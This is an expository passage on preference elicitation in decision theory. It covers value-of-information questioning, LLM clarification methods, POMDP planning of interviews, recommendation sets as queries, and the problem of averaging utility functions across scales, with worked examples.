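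The answer also cuts off one side of the Gaussian, so the remainder is no longer Gaussian. To choose its next question, the program approximates the remainder with a Gaussian. To estimate the expected loss, it uses the exact distribution. The approximation might therefore lead it to a worse question, but doesn't distort its estimate of when to stop.

### The test on 51 women's utilities

Chajewska and colleagues tested the program on the prenatal data, the utility functions of 51 pregnant women. They divided the functions into five sets and tested the program on each set in turn, using a prior estimated from the other four (five-fold cross-validation). Each prior thus came from about 41 women. They ran the test separately for every possible age of the mother, since age changes the probability of Down's syndrome, and assumed that the utilities don't depend on age. The ranges in the table show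 how the averages varied with age.

| | Looser threshold | Threshold of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Fewest and most questions | 2 and 16 | 3 and 16 |
| Average loss after the last question | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

The standard gamble would take about 350 questions to measure 70 outcomes, far more than even the worst case of 16. The average loss was similar to that of the 1998 clustering system at the looser threshold and much lower at the tighter one.

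The largest losses deserve as much attention as the averages. The threshold limits only the expected loss under the program's prior, so it doesn't guarantee a small loss for any individual woman. At the looser threshold, one woman would have received advice that lowered her utility by 0.28, more than a quarter of the distance between the best and worst outcomes in the model. The tighter threshold reduced the largest loss to 0.087 but required roughly twice as many questions on average. A clinic would have to decide whether protecting the few patients whom the prior describes badly justifies asking everybody a few more questions.

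The program's own estimate of the loss started high, because the prior was broad, and approached the actual loss as the answers came in. It was usually too high, and Chajewska and colleagues took this as a sign that the program would not stop too early. But it can still be far too low for an unusual patient, as the loss of 0.28 shows.

The questions were also fairly easy, because most were well away from the point of indifference, where errors are more likely. The first split point was on average 0.41 away from the woman's own utility, the second 0.21 and the third 0.13, and the average over 20 questions was 0.21. Chajewska and colleagues suggested that advice from a short interview might be better than advice from a full one, because the patient would make fewer errors from fatigue. Their experiment couldn't test this, since the answers came from recorded utility functions and fatigue couldn't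 affect them.

The experiment was simpler than the method in other ways too. Its priors were uncorrelated Gaussians, and the program might have needed fewer questions with correlated ones. It also treated all questions as equally hard, although Chajewska and colleagues pointed out that some are harder than others. For instance, it is easier to answer a second question in a row about the same outcome than to return to an outcome from several questions earlier. They thought it would be easy to subtract a penalty for difficulty from a question's value.

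The program takes every answer as true, which is a more serious simplification. If a patient misunderstands the question about 0.6 and says no when her utility is 0.9, the program rules out everything above 0.6. It recommends the safe treatment, which is 0.3 worse for her, and calculates an expected loss of zero. No later answer can bring the excluded values back. The program can avoid this by assigning some probability to wrong answers. If one answer in ten is wrong, the question about 0.6 raises the expected utility from 0.60 to 0.654 instead of 0.68. The first answer then leaves some uncertainty, so it may be worth asking another question to check it.

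The program calculates each question's value as if it were the last question. Chajewska and colleagues call this value myopic. Looking only one question ahead can lead to the wrong choice, but they settled for it because considering every possible sequence of future questions is intractable.

### Language models that decide whether to ask

The prenatal program needed a hand-built influence diagram and a database of interviews. Someone who asks a language model to book a flight to London provides neither, and doesn't mention a budget, a departure time or any dislike of layovers. In 2026 at least two research groups had language models estimate the missing quantities, then used the value of information to decide whether to ask a question or act. Both groups cite Howard's paper but not Chajewska and colleagues.

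In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) start with a list of things the user might want and have the model assign a probability to each. For each possible question, the model predicts how likely each answer is, then reassigns the probabilities as if it had received that answer. Questions are multiple-choice or yes-or-no, which keeps the number of answers small. A short calculation gives each question's value, and the method subtracts a fixed penalty for asking it. The model sends the user the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a net value above zero.

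This stopping rule differs from a threshold on expected loss. In the example with two treatments, the best question is worth 0.08. With a penalty of 0.10 per question, a program using the rule of Dong and colleagues would ask nothing and accept an expected loss of 0.08, while the prenatal program, with its threshold of 0.02, would ask. The penalty protects the user's time, but can result in worse advice than the threshold would allow. Someone has to choose a number in either case, but a penalty must also be in the same units as the utility of the result, and it is awkward to measure a few seconds of irritation on the same scale as a diagnosis.

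Dong and colleagues tested the value-of-information method on four tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models had to identify one of 100 animals, for 1 point, or diagnose one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, for 10 points. They also had to predict which of three flights a user would prefer after seeing five of the user's earlier choices, and shop online from instructions with details removed. The other methods were to ask a fixed number of questions, ask until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold, ask when the model was unsure, or never ask. The researchers tuned these methods for each condition but did not tune the value-of-information method, which still matched or beat the best of them in 18 of 20 conditions.

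The results for Gemini on the animals and diseases together show where the method has trouble. The scores are net of the cost of questions:

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best tuned rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asks) |

At the highest cost, the method did worse than a model that asked nothing. This shouldn't happen on average if the probabilities are accurate, because the method only asks when it expects to gain more than the question costs, so the negative score suggests that the model overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues also compared the models' stated probabilities with how often the models were right, and found the probabilities reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. The prenatal program could take its probabilities from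 other patients' interviews, but this method relies on the model's own judgement, and errors in the probabilities affect both which question it asks and when it stops.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, replace the fixed list of possibilities with several hypotheses that a language model writes about what the user wants. In their method, REVOIR, the model scores how well each hypothesis fits the conversation. It then proposes questions, simulates the user's answers, revises the hypotheses, and estimates how good its best action would be afterwards. REVOIR also accounts for the fact that a user may correct a wrong action. A correction supplies information just as an answer does, so acting first can be better when mistakes are easy to fix.

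One test of REVOIR used ADAPT, a simulated kitchen in which an agent prepares meals for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Given descriptions of users as examples, REVOIR satisfied 58.8 percent of those users' preferences and 56.0 percent of new users' preferences. A model that earlier researchers had trained specifically to ask questions in this task satisfied about 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions. An agent that always asked scored about six percentage points lower than REVOIR.

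Part of this lead came from the example descriptions of other users. Without them, REVOIR satisfied 51.5 and 49.5 percent, about as much as the agent that always asked, though it still asked only an eleventh as many questions. Like the database of earlier patients in 2000, the examples give the program information about what people tend to want before it asks the current user anything.

The second test compared value of information with information gain, the expected reduction in entropy. Other researchers still use information gain. *CLAIM* (2026), for example, describes a method in which several language models answer a query before and after a simulated reply to each candidate question, and which selects the question that most reduces the spread of their answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a version of REVOIR that maximised information gain and compared it with the original on ambiguous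 factual queries. When the assistant's first answer was final, the two versions gave answers of about the same quality, but with GPT-5.4-mini, methods based on reducing uncertainty asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as the original. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR gave the best answers of all the methods. In a comparison on a smaller model, it was also the only method that asked fewer questions when users could correct it. Its questions and corrections together were still fewer than the questions it asked when the first answer was final.

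Giving a model more time to reason did not work as well as the calculation. When GPT-5.4-mini was left to decide when to ask questions, it asked very few at the higher reasoning settings and gave worse answers than REVOIR. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think it spent the extra reasoning on composing an answer rather than on checking whether it had understood the query. They saw similar trends in other small models but did not test the strongest models available in 2026.

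Both of their tests used simulated users. On the factual queries, human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the automatic scores for answer quality in 41 of 57. That is decent agreement about single replies, but it doesn't show how people would react to a series of questions. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, as the prenatal program did, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list planning further ahead as a next step.

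## Planning a whole sequence of questions

A program that values each question as if it were the last gives every question a value of zero when no single answer would change its recommendation. It then stops asking, even if two or three answers together would lead to a much better decision. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier proposed planning the whole sequence of questions instead.

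### The interview as a POMDP

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the program receives an observation after each action, and the model specifies how probable each observation is in each hidden state. The program maintains a belief, a probability distribution over the states, and updates it by Bayes' rule. A policy assigns an action to every belief. Doshi and Roy (2008), in *The Permutable POMDP*, mention a robotic wheelchair that has to find out which of ten places its user wants to go. The destination is the hidden state, and the observations are the user's words, which the wheelchair may mishear. It can ask again, which takes a little time, or set off and risk going to the wrong place.

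In Boutilier's formulation, the hidden state is the user's utility function, which stays the same throughout the interview. The program can ask a question q, with a penalty c(q) for the user's time and effort, or make a decision d, which ends the interview and yields that decision's expected utility. The observations are the user's answers, which are wrong with a known probability.

Suppose again that a patient's utility for a treatment could be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that she says it is above 0.6. If 3 percent of answers are wrong, the probability that it really is above 0.6 rises from 0.4 to

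0.4 × 0.97 / (0.4 × 0.97 + 0.6 × 0.03) = 0.956

The lower values keep a probability of 0.044, so later answers can still correct a mistake.

The value V(b) of a belief b is the expected result of acting as well as possible from there on. It is the highest of the values Q of all available decisions and questions:

V(b) = max Q(x, b), over all decisions and questions x

Q(d, b) = Σₒ p(o | d) · E_b[u(o)]

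Q(q, b) = −c(q) + γ Σₐ P(a | q, b) · V(b_a)

Here E_b is the average under the belief b, b_a is the belief after answer a, and γ is the discount factor. Boutilier writes the cost with a plus sign, so its value must be negative. These are Bellman equations, in which the value of acting now depends on the value of the situations that may follow. A myopic program would replace V(b_a) with the value of the best decision after answer a. In the full equation, V(b_a) also includes the option of asking another question. The program stops asking when a decision has the highest value, so it doesn't need a separate threshold for the expected loss.

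In this model only the program plans, whereas in the assistance games of later alignment research the person plans too. Boutilier points out that a seller could use the same method to predict purchases and maximise profit rather than to serve the user, and that users might then want to conceal their preferences.

### Seven outcomes and no useful first question

Boutilier illustrates the problem with an abstract example of seven outcomes. One can picture the first six as towns around a lake. The user loves two neighbouring towns and dislikes the other four, and the program assigns equal probability to each of the six possible pairs. A loved town has a utility between 0.9 and 1, and a disliked one between 0 and 0.1. The seventh outcome is a town elsewhere, with a utility between 0.7 and 0.8.

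The program has to buy her a ticket. Ticket 1 takes her to town 1 or town 2 with equal chances, ticket 2 to town 2 or town 3, and so on up to ticket 6, which takes her to town 6 or town 1. Ticket 7 always takes her to town 7. If the program asks no questions, ticket 7 is worth 0.75 on average and each of the others 0.35.

Suppose the program asks about town 6 and learns that she loves it. The other loved town is then 5 or 1. Ticket 5 has an even chance of including both loved towns, which is worth 0.95, and an even chance of including only one, which is worth 0.5. The average is 0.725, still less than 0.75. A question with a higher threshold, such as whether town 6 is worth more than 0.98, can raise this average slightly but never above 0.75. If she doesn't love town 6, four pairs remain and the lake tickets are worth even less on average. A myopic program therefore gives every question a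 value of zero and buys ticket 7.

A program that looks ahead can find the pair. If she loves town 6, it asks about town 5, and the answer settles the matter. If she doesn't, it asks about town 4 and then town 3. The best result depends on how many questions the program may ask:

| Most questions allowed | Expected utility before costs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.95 |

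The full plan takes 2.67 questions on average and is worth about 0.90 after subtracting Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question. In his example, 3 percent of answers are also wrong, which lowers the value to about 0.85, still well above 0.75. These figures leave out discounting, which can matter as much as the penalty. With γ = 0.95, the value he used in another experiment, each question would also reduce the value of everything after it by 5 percent. The plan would then be worth only 0.74, and the program would do better to buy ticket 7 straight away.

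Abbas's entropy method doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Asking whether town 7 is worth more than 0.75 is useless but yields a full bit of information, while asking whether the user loves town 6 yields only 0.92 bits.

Boutilier acknowledged that Chajewska and colleagues' program could also look several questions ahead. But it would have to do so while the user waited, and for one particular prior. A POMDP policy covers every possible belief, so a program can compute it in advance and use it with any user.

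### Approximating the value of a question

Nobody can solve these Bellman equations exactly in a problem of realistic size, because there are infinitely many possible beliefs and questions. Boutilier approximated the value of questions with quadratic formulas, one for each outcome the program could ask about. He started with beliefs in which each utility is equally likely to take any value between a lower and an upper limit. With n outcomes, each formula takes the 2n limits and the threshold as inputs.

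To learn the formulas' weights, the program repeatedly draws a belief and a question at random, calculates the right-hand side of the Bellman equation using the current formulas, and adjusts the weights to bring the formula closer to the result. Boutilier first trained it on interviews with one question, because a decision always follows the answer and the program can calculate that decision's value exactly. He then moved on to interviews of any length.

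Beliefs about the user's utility can become more complex with each answer. In the patient example, her answer splits one range into two parts, 0 to 0.6 with a weight of 0.044 and 0.6 to 1 with a weight of 0.956. Each further answer can double the number of parts, so ten answers could produce 1,024. Boutilier's program dropped the parts with little weight.

To value a question under such a mixture, the program averages the question's values for the separate parts. This average is only an upper limit, although Boutilier presents it as exact, because it assumes that the true part will be known by the time the program has to act. If it were already known which pair of towns the user loved, a pointless question about town 7 would reduce the value by 0.02, to 0.93. The average over the six possible pairs is also 0.93, even though the pair is unknown and the question can't reveal it. If the program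 follows the plan above after asking, the question's true value is about 0.83, so the method overvalues even a useless question.

Boutilier measured the quality of the formulas by the Bellman error, the difference between the two sides of the equation. In a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the average error was about 2.5 percent after 3.3 hours on a desktop computer of the time. The seven-outcome problem had a similar error, and its main phase of training took nearly eight hours. A problem with 20 outcomes and 30 decisions took about 38 hours. He also tried an auction in which the program had to bid low, medium or high for each of four goods, which gives 81 decisions and 16 possible sets of goods. After training, the program could choose its next action in a few hundredths of a second.

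In the seven-outcome problem, the program found the user's pair with sensible sequences of questions like those above. It generally asked few questions, but Boutilier reports that it frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical ones. In some runs it kept asking about one outcome when it already had enough information to make the best decision. He attributed this to the crudeness of the quadratic formulas. Their average error of 0.025 is larger than the 0.02 penalty for each question in this problem, so the program often couldn't determine whether another question was worth asking. Overvaluing questions under mixtures probably made the loops more likely.

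The Bellman error is a weak indicator of how good the final decisions are. Boutilier left the systematic count of questions, and the comparison with the myopic strategy, to a longer version of the paper. The published results show that planning ahead can matter a great deal in an example built for the purpose, but not how often it matters in practice. Braziunas and Boutilier later returned to myopic questions for a problem with 26 attributes, where the calculation was fast enough to use during an interview.

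*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) provides some newer evidence from language models, using simulated games of Twenty Questions about animals with questions from GPT-5. The researchers stopped games after zero to ten questions, generated four candidates for the next one, and simulated eight continuations of up to five questions for each candidate. The best candidate for immediate information was also the best given the continuations more often late in the game than early on. If this holds for preferences too, looking ahead would help most with the first few questions. But the test used a small sample of possible questions and measured information about the animal, with no decision at stake.

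### Using symmetry to plan faster

Doshi and Roy made planning much faster for a simpler kind of problem, in which the user wants one of n things and the program has to find out which. Suppose a program has to turn on either the television or the CD player. If there is a 90 percent probability that the user wants one of them, the program should take the same kind of action whichever one it is. It can therefore sort the probabilities from highest to lowest, look up the kind of action for the sorted list, and apply that action to the most likely request. With five possible requests, one sorted list can stand for up to 120 beliefs.

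In the test problem, carrying out the right request earns 100 points and carrying out a wrong one loses 200. If the program is 60 percent sure of its guess, acting at once earns an average of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20 points. Asking the user to confirm the request loses 1 point if the guess is right and 5 if it is wrong, an average loss of 2.6, so the program should ask. The same calculation applies whatever the request is.

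Doshi and Roy tested their method with 5 to 50 possible requests. It was orders of magnitude faster than a standard approximate solver and earned about the same reward. When they limited both methods to 100 sample beliefs, the standard solver's policies got worse as the number of requests grew, while their method's policies stayed close to the best possible.

The shortcut requires the problem to stay the same after any reshuffling of the hidden states. All mistakes must be equally bad, and all requests equally hard to recognise. This is a reasonable approximation for a media player, but not for prenatal testing, where some errors are far worse than others. Even the lake example fails the condition. Rotating the towns doesn't change the problem, but swapping two pairs can, because a ticket for a neighbouring pair is worth 0.5 and a ticket for a pair across the lake only 0.05. Doshi and Roy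 suggest that where the symmetry is only approximate, a program could solve the symmetric version first and use the result as a starting point.

### Shortlists that serve as questions

The questions so far have been separate from the recommendation. Online shops often combine the two by showing a customer a few products and asking which she likes best. Her choice tells the program something about her utilities, and she may also buy what she picks. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that, under fairly general conditions, the best set of products to recommend is also the best set to ask about if the program looks only one question ahead. It then doesn't have to choose between learning about the customer and showing her products she is likely to want.

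A set S of options has one value as a shortlist and another as a question. If the user always picks her favourite, the value of the shortlist is the expected utility of the best option in it:

shortlist value = E[max u(x)], over the options x in S

As a question, S is worth the expected utility of what the program recommends after hearing her choice, which can be any option y, whether or not it is in S:

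question value = Σₓ P(x chosen) · max E[u(y) | x chosen]

The question value can't be lower than the shortlist value, because the program can always recommend the option she picked.

*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) includes an example with four laptops, in which half the customers care only about battery life and half only about speed.

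| Laptop | Battery life | Speed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 1 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| D | 1 | 0.05 | 0.525 |

B and C have the highest expected utilities, but as a shortlist the pair is worth only 0.6. As a question, it is worth 1, because the program can base its recommendation on the answer. A customer who picks B must care about speed, so the program can recommend A, and it can recommend D to a customer who picks C. Replacing B and C with these two recommendations gives the pair A and D, which is worth 1 both as a shortlist and as a question.

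The proof uses the same replacement. For any question, the options that the program would recommend after each possible answer form a new shortlist. The user can choose among these options herself, so she does at least as well as when the program chooses one for her, and the shortlist is worth at least as much as the original question. Since a set is never worth less as a question than as a shortlist, the best shortlist must also be a best question of the same size.

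This result also helps with the lake example. Suppose the program offers the user a choice between ticket 7 and ticket 1. One time in six she loves the pair on ticket 1 and gains 0.2, so the choice is worth about 0.033, more than the 0.02 deducted for asking. A myopic program would therefore ask this question, although it assigns no value to any question about a single town. It would then offer the other tickets one by one and, if her answers were correct, would find the right one after 3.3 questions on average, compared with 2.67 for the planned interview. So the myopic method's failure in this example depends partly on which questions the program may ask.

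The theorem also saves computing time. To value a question exactly, the program has to search all the options for the best recommendation after each answer, but it can value a shortlist without that search. A faster method, query iteration, starts with some set of options and repeats the replacement step until the set's value stops rising. It can get stuck on a set that isn't the best, but usually finds a good one. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, give these times for finding a good set:

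| Method | 187 options | 506 options |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search for the best question | 1,815 seconds | 2 weeks |
| Exact search for the best shortlist | 405 seconds | 2 days |
| Adding the most useful option one at a time | 1.02 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
| Query iteration | 0.15 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

The equivalence is exact if users always pick their favourite. It also holds if they pick each of the other options with the same small probability, provided the program may use fewer than the maximum number of options. In a more realistic model, users make more mistakes when options are close in value, and the best shortlist may be slightly worse than the best question. For example, if users choose wrongly 27 percent of the time between two options that differ by 0.1, the best pair to recommend falls short of the best question by at most 0.028. With much more noise, Viappiani and Boutilier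 found a case where the best shortlist and the best question were different pairs, but differed in value by only 0.015. In 2009 they also proved a version of the theorem for programs that don't use probabilities and judge a recommendation by its largest possible loss.

All versions assume that the user wants just one item, so a shortlist is worth as much as the item she picks from it. They also look only one question ahead, so choosing the best shortlist at each step may not lead to the best interview. In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019), Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, including Boutilier, extended the approach to catalogues too large to check item by item. Their program first designs imaginary items that would make a good question, then replaces them with the closest real ones. They note that a POMDP could plan the whole sequence, but they too choose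 each question by its immediate value because this is simpler.

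## Whether different possible utility functions can be averaged

A program with a prior over utilities recommends the decision that does best on average over the utility functions the user might have. Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, asks when this average makes sense. The expected expected utility, or EEU, of a decision d is

EEU(d) = Σ P(u) · EU_u(d)

The sum runs over the possible utility functions u. The program averages first over outcomes and then over utility functions, hence the doubled word.

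The unit and zero point of a utility function are arbitrary, so if u describes someone's preferences, a·u + b describes them equally well for any positive a and any b. This doesn't matter when the program uses only one function, but an average combines numbers from different functions. Boutilier points out that the resulting decisions are sensitive to which equivalent version of each function is used.

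Suppose two utility functions, u₁ and u₂, are equally likely, and the program has to choose between X and Y:

| | u₁ | u₂ | EEU | 2 × u₂ | EEU using 2 × u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Doubling u₂ doesn't change the preferences it describes, but it makes the program switch from X to Y. The switch happens once the multiplier exceeds 1.25. Adding a constant to u₂ doesn't affect the choice, because it raises the EEU of X and Y by the same amount.

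Doubling u₂, which only changes its unit, favours Y as much as making u₂ twice as likely as u₁ would. So a program could have an accurate prior, taken from thousands of patients, and still give one kind of patient double weight because of the unit someone used to record their utilities.

The decision to ask a question also depends on the units. With the original numbers, learning which function is right would raise the expected result from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4. With u₂ doubled, the gain is 0.5. A program that subtracts 0.45 for the user's trouble would ask only in the second case. The expected loss that Chajewska and colleagues compare with a threshold depends on the units in the same way.

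### The argument for averaging on a common scale

Boutilier looked to the axioms of decision theory for conditions under which EEU gives sensible decisions. As Houlding reports the argument, it rests on an assumption called extremum equivalence. Every possible utility function must have the same best outcome and the same worst outcome, and must give each of them the same number, say 1 and 0. One can then view a decision as a compound gamble, which first draws a utility function and then plays a standard gamble. With the usual axioms filled in, the steps are these:

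1. Under any one function u, each outcome o is exactly as good as a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability u(o) and the worst otherwise. (This is the continuity axiom.)
2. Replacing each outcome by its lottery doesn't change how good a decision is. Under u, decision d is therefore as good as a chance EU_u(d) of the best outcome. (This is the independence axiom.)
3. Since the program doesn't know u, it treats d as a gamble in which u comes up with probability P(u) and the best outcome then follows with probability EU_u(d).
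4. Only the overall chances matter in a gamble with several stages, so d is as good as a chance Σ P(u) · EU_u(d) of the best outcome. This number is the EEU.
5. Every possible function ranks a higher chance of the best outcome above a lower one, so the program should choose the decision with the highest EEU.

If u₁ and u₂ share a best and a worst outcome in this way, X amounts to a 50 percent chance of the best outcome and Y to a 40 percent chance. The common scale also rules out doubling u₂, because a utility of 1.6 would make Y better than the best outcome.

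The fourth step is the questionable one. X offers a chance of the best outcome only if u₁ is right, and Y only if u₂ is. Adding these chances together assumes that the best outcome is the same improvement on the worst whichever function is right. Assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best under both functions builds in this assumption. A person's choices cannot confirm it, because she has only one utility function and never chooses between the two.

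Who faces the gamble also matters. In Cyert and DeGroot's theory of adaptive utility, the person is unsure of her own tastes and faces both stages. A patient who knows her own tastes faces only the second stage, while the program or its designer faces the first, so the axioms must govern the program's or designer's preferences among compound gambles rather than the patient's.

One of Houlding's examples can show how much the average depends on the assumption. The outcomes are prizes from 0 to 100, and the person's attitude to risk is uncertain. The possible utility functions have the form a·log(r + θ) + b, where r is the prize and θ is 10, 20 or 30. Lower values of θ represent more cautious people. Houlding chooses a and b so that a prize of 0 has utility 0 and a prize of 100 has utility 1 under all three functions.

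Suppose the three utility functions are equally likely and the choice is between a sure 28 and an even chance of 100 or nothing. On a scale from 0 to 100, the sure prize has utilities of 0.557, 0.489 and 0.450, an average of 0.498, so the gamble is slightly better at 0.5. If the scale runs from 0 to 1,000 instead, although neither option can pay more than 100, the sure prize averages 0.2328 and the gamble 0.2317, so the program should take the sure prize. Both scales satisfy extremum equivalence. But a prize of 100 and a prize of 1,000 can't both be worth the same to all three kinds of people, and the axioms give no reason to choose one assumption over the other.

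### Users who disagree about the worst outcome

For elicitation, extremum equivalence means that a program must be given the best and worst outcomes before it asks its first question, and that every user described by its prior must agree on them. Standard gambles then put all the answers on one scale, because every question refers to the same two outcomes. In their 1998 work on clustering, Chajewska and colleagues assume that the utility functions in their database have been normalised. This assumption affects the size of any nonzero distance between two women's functions, because that size depends on the units. If the distance is zero, each woman can follow the other's best strategy without loss, whatever the units.

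Often people don't agree on the worst outcome. Imagine a choice between two drugs for the same illness. Drug A carries a 10 percent risk of deafness and drug B a 12 percent risk of blindness, and otherwise the patient recovers fully. Half of all patients consider deafness the worst outcome and put blindness at 0.6 on a scale from deafness to full recovery. The other half consider blindness the worst and put deafness at 0.6. The program could fix the scale in at least three ways:

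| Scale | EEU of drug A | EEU of drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery 1, each patient's own worst outcome 0 | 0.930 | 0.916 |
| Recovery 1, deafness 0 for everybody | 0.900 | 0.826 |
| Recovery 1, blindness 0 for everybody | 0.855 | 0.880 |

If blindness is the common zero, patients who dread deafness more give deafness a utility of −1.5, and their preferences dominate the average. If deafness is the zero, the patients who dread blindness more dominate instead. The seemingly fairer option of giving each patient her own zero assumes that the difference in utility between recovery and deafness for one patient equals the difference between recovery and blindness for another.

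One could put the utility functions on a common scale by using an outcome that everybody considers worse than both deafness and blindness. Interviewers in medicine often use painless death. Suppose patients who most fear deafness would accept a 5 percent risk of death to avoid it, while those who most fear blindness would accept a 20 percent risk to avoid that. If death has a utility of 0 and full health a utility of 1, deafness has a utility of 0.95 for the first group and blindness 0.80 for the second, so the program gives the second group's blindness four times the weight of the first group's deafness. This ratio is at least based on the patients' answers. But a patient may accept a large risk of death because she minds blindness very much or because she minds death less than other people do, and a gamble between full health and death can't separate these reasons.

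Houlding considers extremum equivalence unreasonable for many decisions. Someone who has never tasted a banana may not know whether she prefers bananas or apples, and a theory of uncertain preferences should allow for either. Houlding instead ranks pairs of an outcome and a "state of mind", which is a hypothesis about the person's preferences. The best pair gets a utility of 1, the worst gets 0, and hypothetical gambles between these two determine the utilities of the others.

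In Houlding's medical example, a patient doesn't know whether she cares only about a quick recovery or equally about mild side effects. Let t be the score for speed and s the score for side effects, both from 0 (bad) to 1 (good). If only speed matters, her utility is t. If both matter, she judges that the best result would be worth 0.7 on the common scale and the worst 0.2, so her utility is 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.5s + 0.5t). (The thesis prints 0.3 and 0.4 instead of 0.2 and 0.5, which doesn't match her judgements.)

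For example, a fast treatment might have t = 0.8 and s = 0.3, and a gentle one t = 0.6 and s = 1, with both states of mind equally likely. On Houlding's scale, the fast treatment scores higher, at 0.6375 to 0.60. If both functions had to run from 0 to 1, as extremum equivalence requires, the gentle one would score higher, at 0.70 to 0.675.

This freedom requires the patient to make a very strange comparison between a full recovery as someone who cares only about speed and a full recovery as someone who cares about both. Nobody can offer her this choice, since she can't select her own state of mind. Houlding also concedes that ranking every pair would defeat much of the purpose, because she would have to know her preferences after all and would have more things to rank. The method in the thesis therefore requires her to judge only the best and worst outcome under each state of mind, and derives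 the rest from the function's known shape.

The problem is harder when the program's prior comes from a database, because the possible utility functions then belong to different people. Putting them on one scale means comparing one person's gains with another's, and the current user has no special knowledge of how they compare. Another solution is to drop the axiom that any two options are comparable, but the program may then be unable to rank its options at all.

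### Money, narrower priors and rules without a prior

A defender of averaging could measure every utility function in money. Suppose a user with u₁ would pay £100 to have X instead of Y, and a user with u₂ would pay £80 to have Y instead of X. X is then better by £10 on average. Doubling u₂ is no longer an arbitrary change of scale, because it changes the £80 to £160, and the program can ask the user how much they would pay.

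A scale in pounds works well enough for one shopper with a known income and modest purchases. It assumes that a pound is worth the same under every utility function. In a database of different people, it gives more weight to the rich, who will pay more for almost anything. The pregnant women in the Canadian survey who would pay more for better prenatal tests may have cared more about the tests or less about the money, and the scale does not distinguish the two.

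Another reply is to restrict the hypotheses. If all outcomes are sums of money, almost everyone agrees that the largest is best and the smallest worst. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) assumes a utility function that never falls as the amount rises and runs from 0 at the bottom of the range to 1 at the top. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) also assumes that the true function belongs to a set of normalised functions. The agreement is real in such cases, but the choice of range can still affect an average, as the example with prizes of 100 and 1,000 showed.

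When options have several criteria, the normalisation must be chosen carefully. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a user by a list of non-negative weights, one for each criterion. Since only the proportions matter, the method sometimes scales the weights to add up to 1 and sometimes scales them so that their squares add up to 1. Both versions describe one person's preferences equally well, but they give different averages over several possible people.

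For instance, suppose one possible user cares only about the first of two criteria and another, equally likely, cares about both equally. Option P scores 0.35 on the first criterion and 0 on the second, and option Q scores 0 and 1. If each user's weights add up to 1, P has the higher average utility, 0.2625 to 0.25. If the squares of the weights add up to 1 instead, Q has the higher average, 0.354 to 0.299. When every criterion runs from 0 to 1, one reason to prefer weights that add up to 1 is that the utility functions then satisfy extremum equivalence. An option that scores 1 on every criterion has a utility of 1 for every possible user, and one that scores 0 on every criterion has a utility of 0.

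A restricted prior also permanently excludes some people. For example, if it covers only patients who dread deafness most, it excludes those who dread blindness most. The program would at least have to first ask each user which outcomes she considers best and worst, and have another way to advise users whose answers don't fit the prior.

The last reply is to do without a prior. Minimax regret chooses the decision with the smallest worst-case loss, where loss is measured against the best decision under the same utility function. It never averages over utility functions, but it does compare losses from different functions, so its choice still depends on how they are scaled. In the example with u₁ and u₂, choosing X could lose 0.8 (if u₂ is right) and choosing Y could lose 1 (if u₁ is right), so the rule selects X. If u₂ is doubled, the possible loss from X becomes 1.6, so the rule selects Y.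 The switch comes at the same multiplier as before, 1.25.

Minimax regret therefore needs a common scale as much as EEU does. In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), Braziunas and Boutilier follow the custom of setting the best outcome to 1 and the worst to 0. Maximin, which picks the decision with the highest worst-case value, is even more sensitive because it also depends on the zero points. With the original numbers, X and Y both have a worst case of 0. Adding 0.5 to every value of u₂ raises X's worst case to 0.5 but leaves Y's at 0.

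Some rules avoid the problem because they only compare options within each possible function. A program can drop any option that another matches or beats under every function, as Ha and Haddawy's did. This rule is safe but often leaves more than one option, and it would keep both X and Y. A program with a prior could also choose the option that is most likely to be the best. That rule would choose an option that is barely the best for 51 percent of users even if the other 49 percent object to it very strongly. To account for the strength of their objection, the program would again need a common scale.

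## Deciding by minimax regret when there is no prior

A new car-hire website has no records of earlier customers, so it has no sensible prior over their utility functions. It has only the current customer's answers, which define a feasible set, U, containing every utility function consistent with them. If her reply to a bound query puts an estate car's utility at 0.5 or more, U contains only functions that do the same. The website can't average over U without deciding how probable each function is. But it can calculate the most she could lose by taking each option instead of the best one, and minimax regret recommends the option for which this maximum loss is smallest.

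### Maximum regret in a small example

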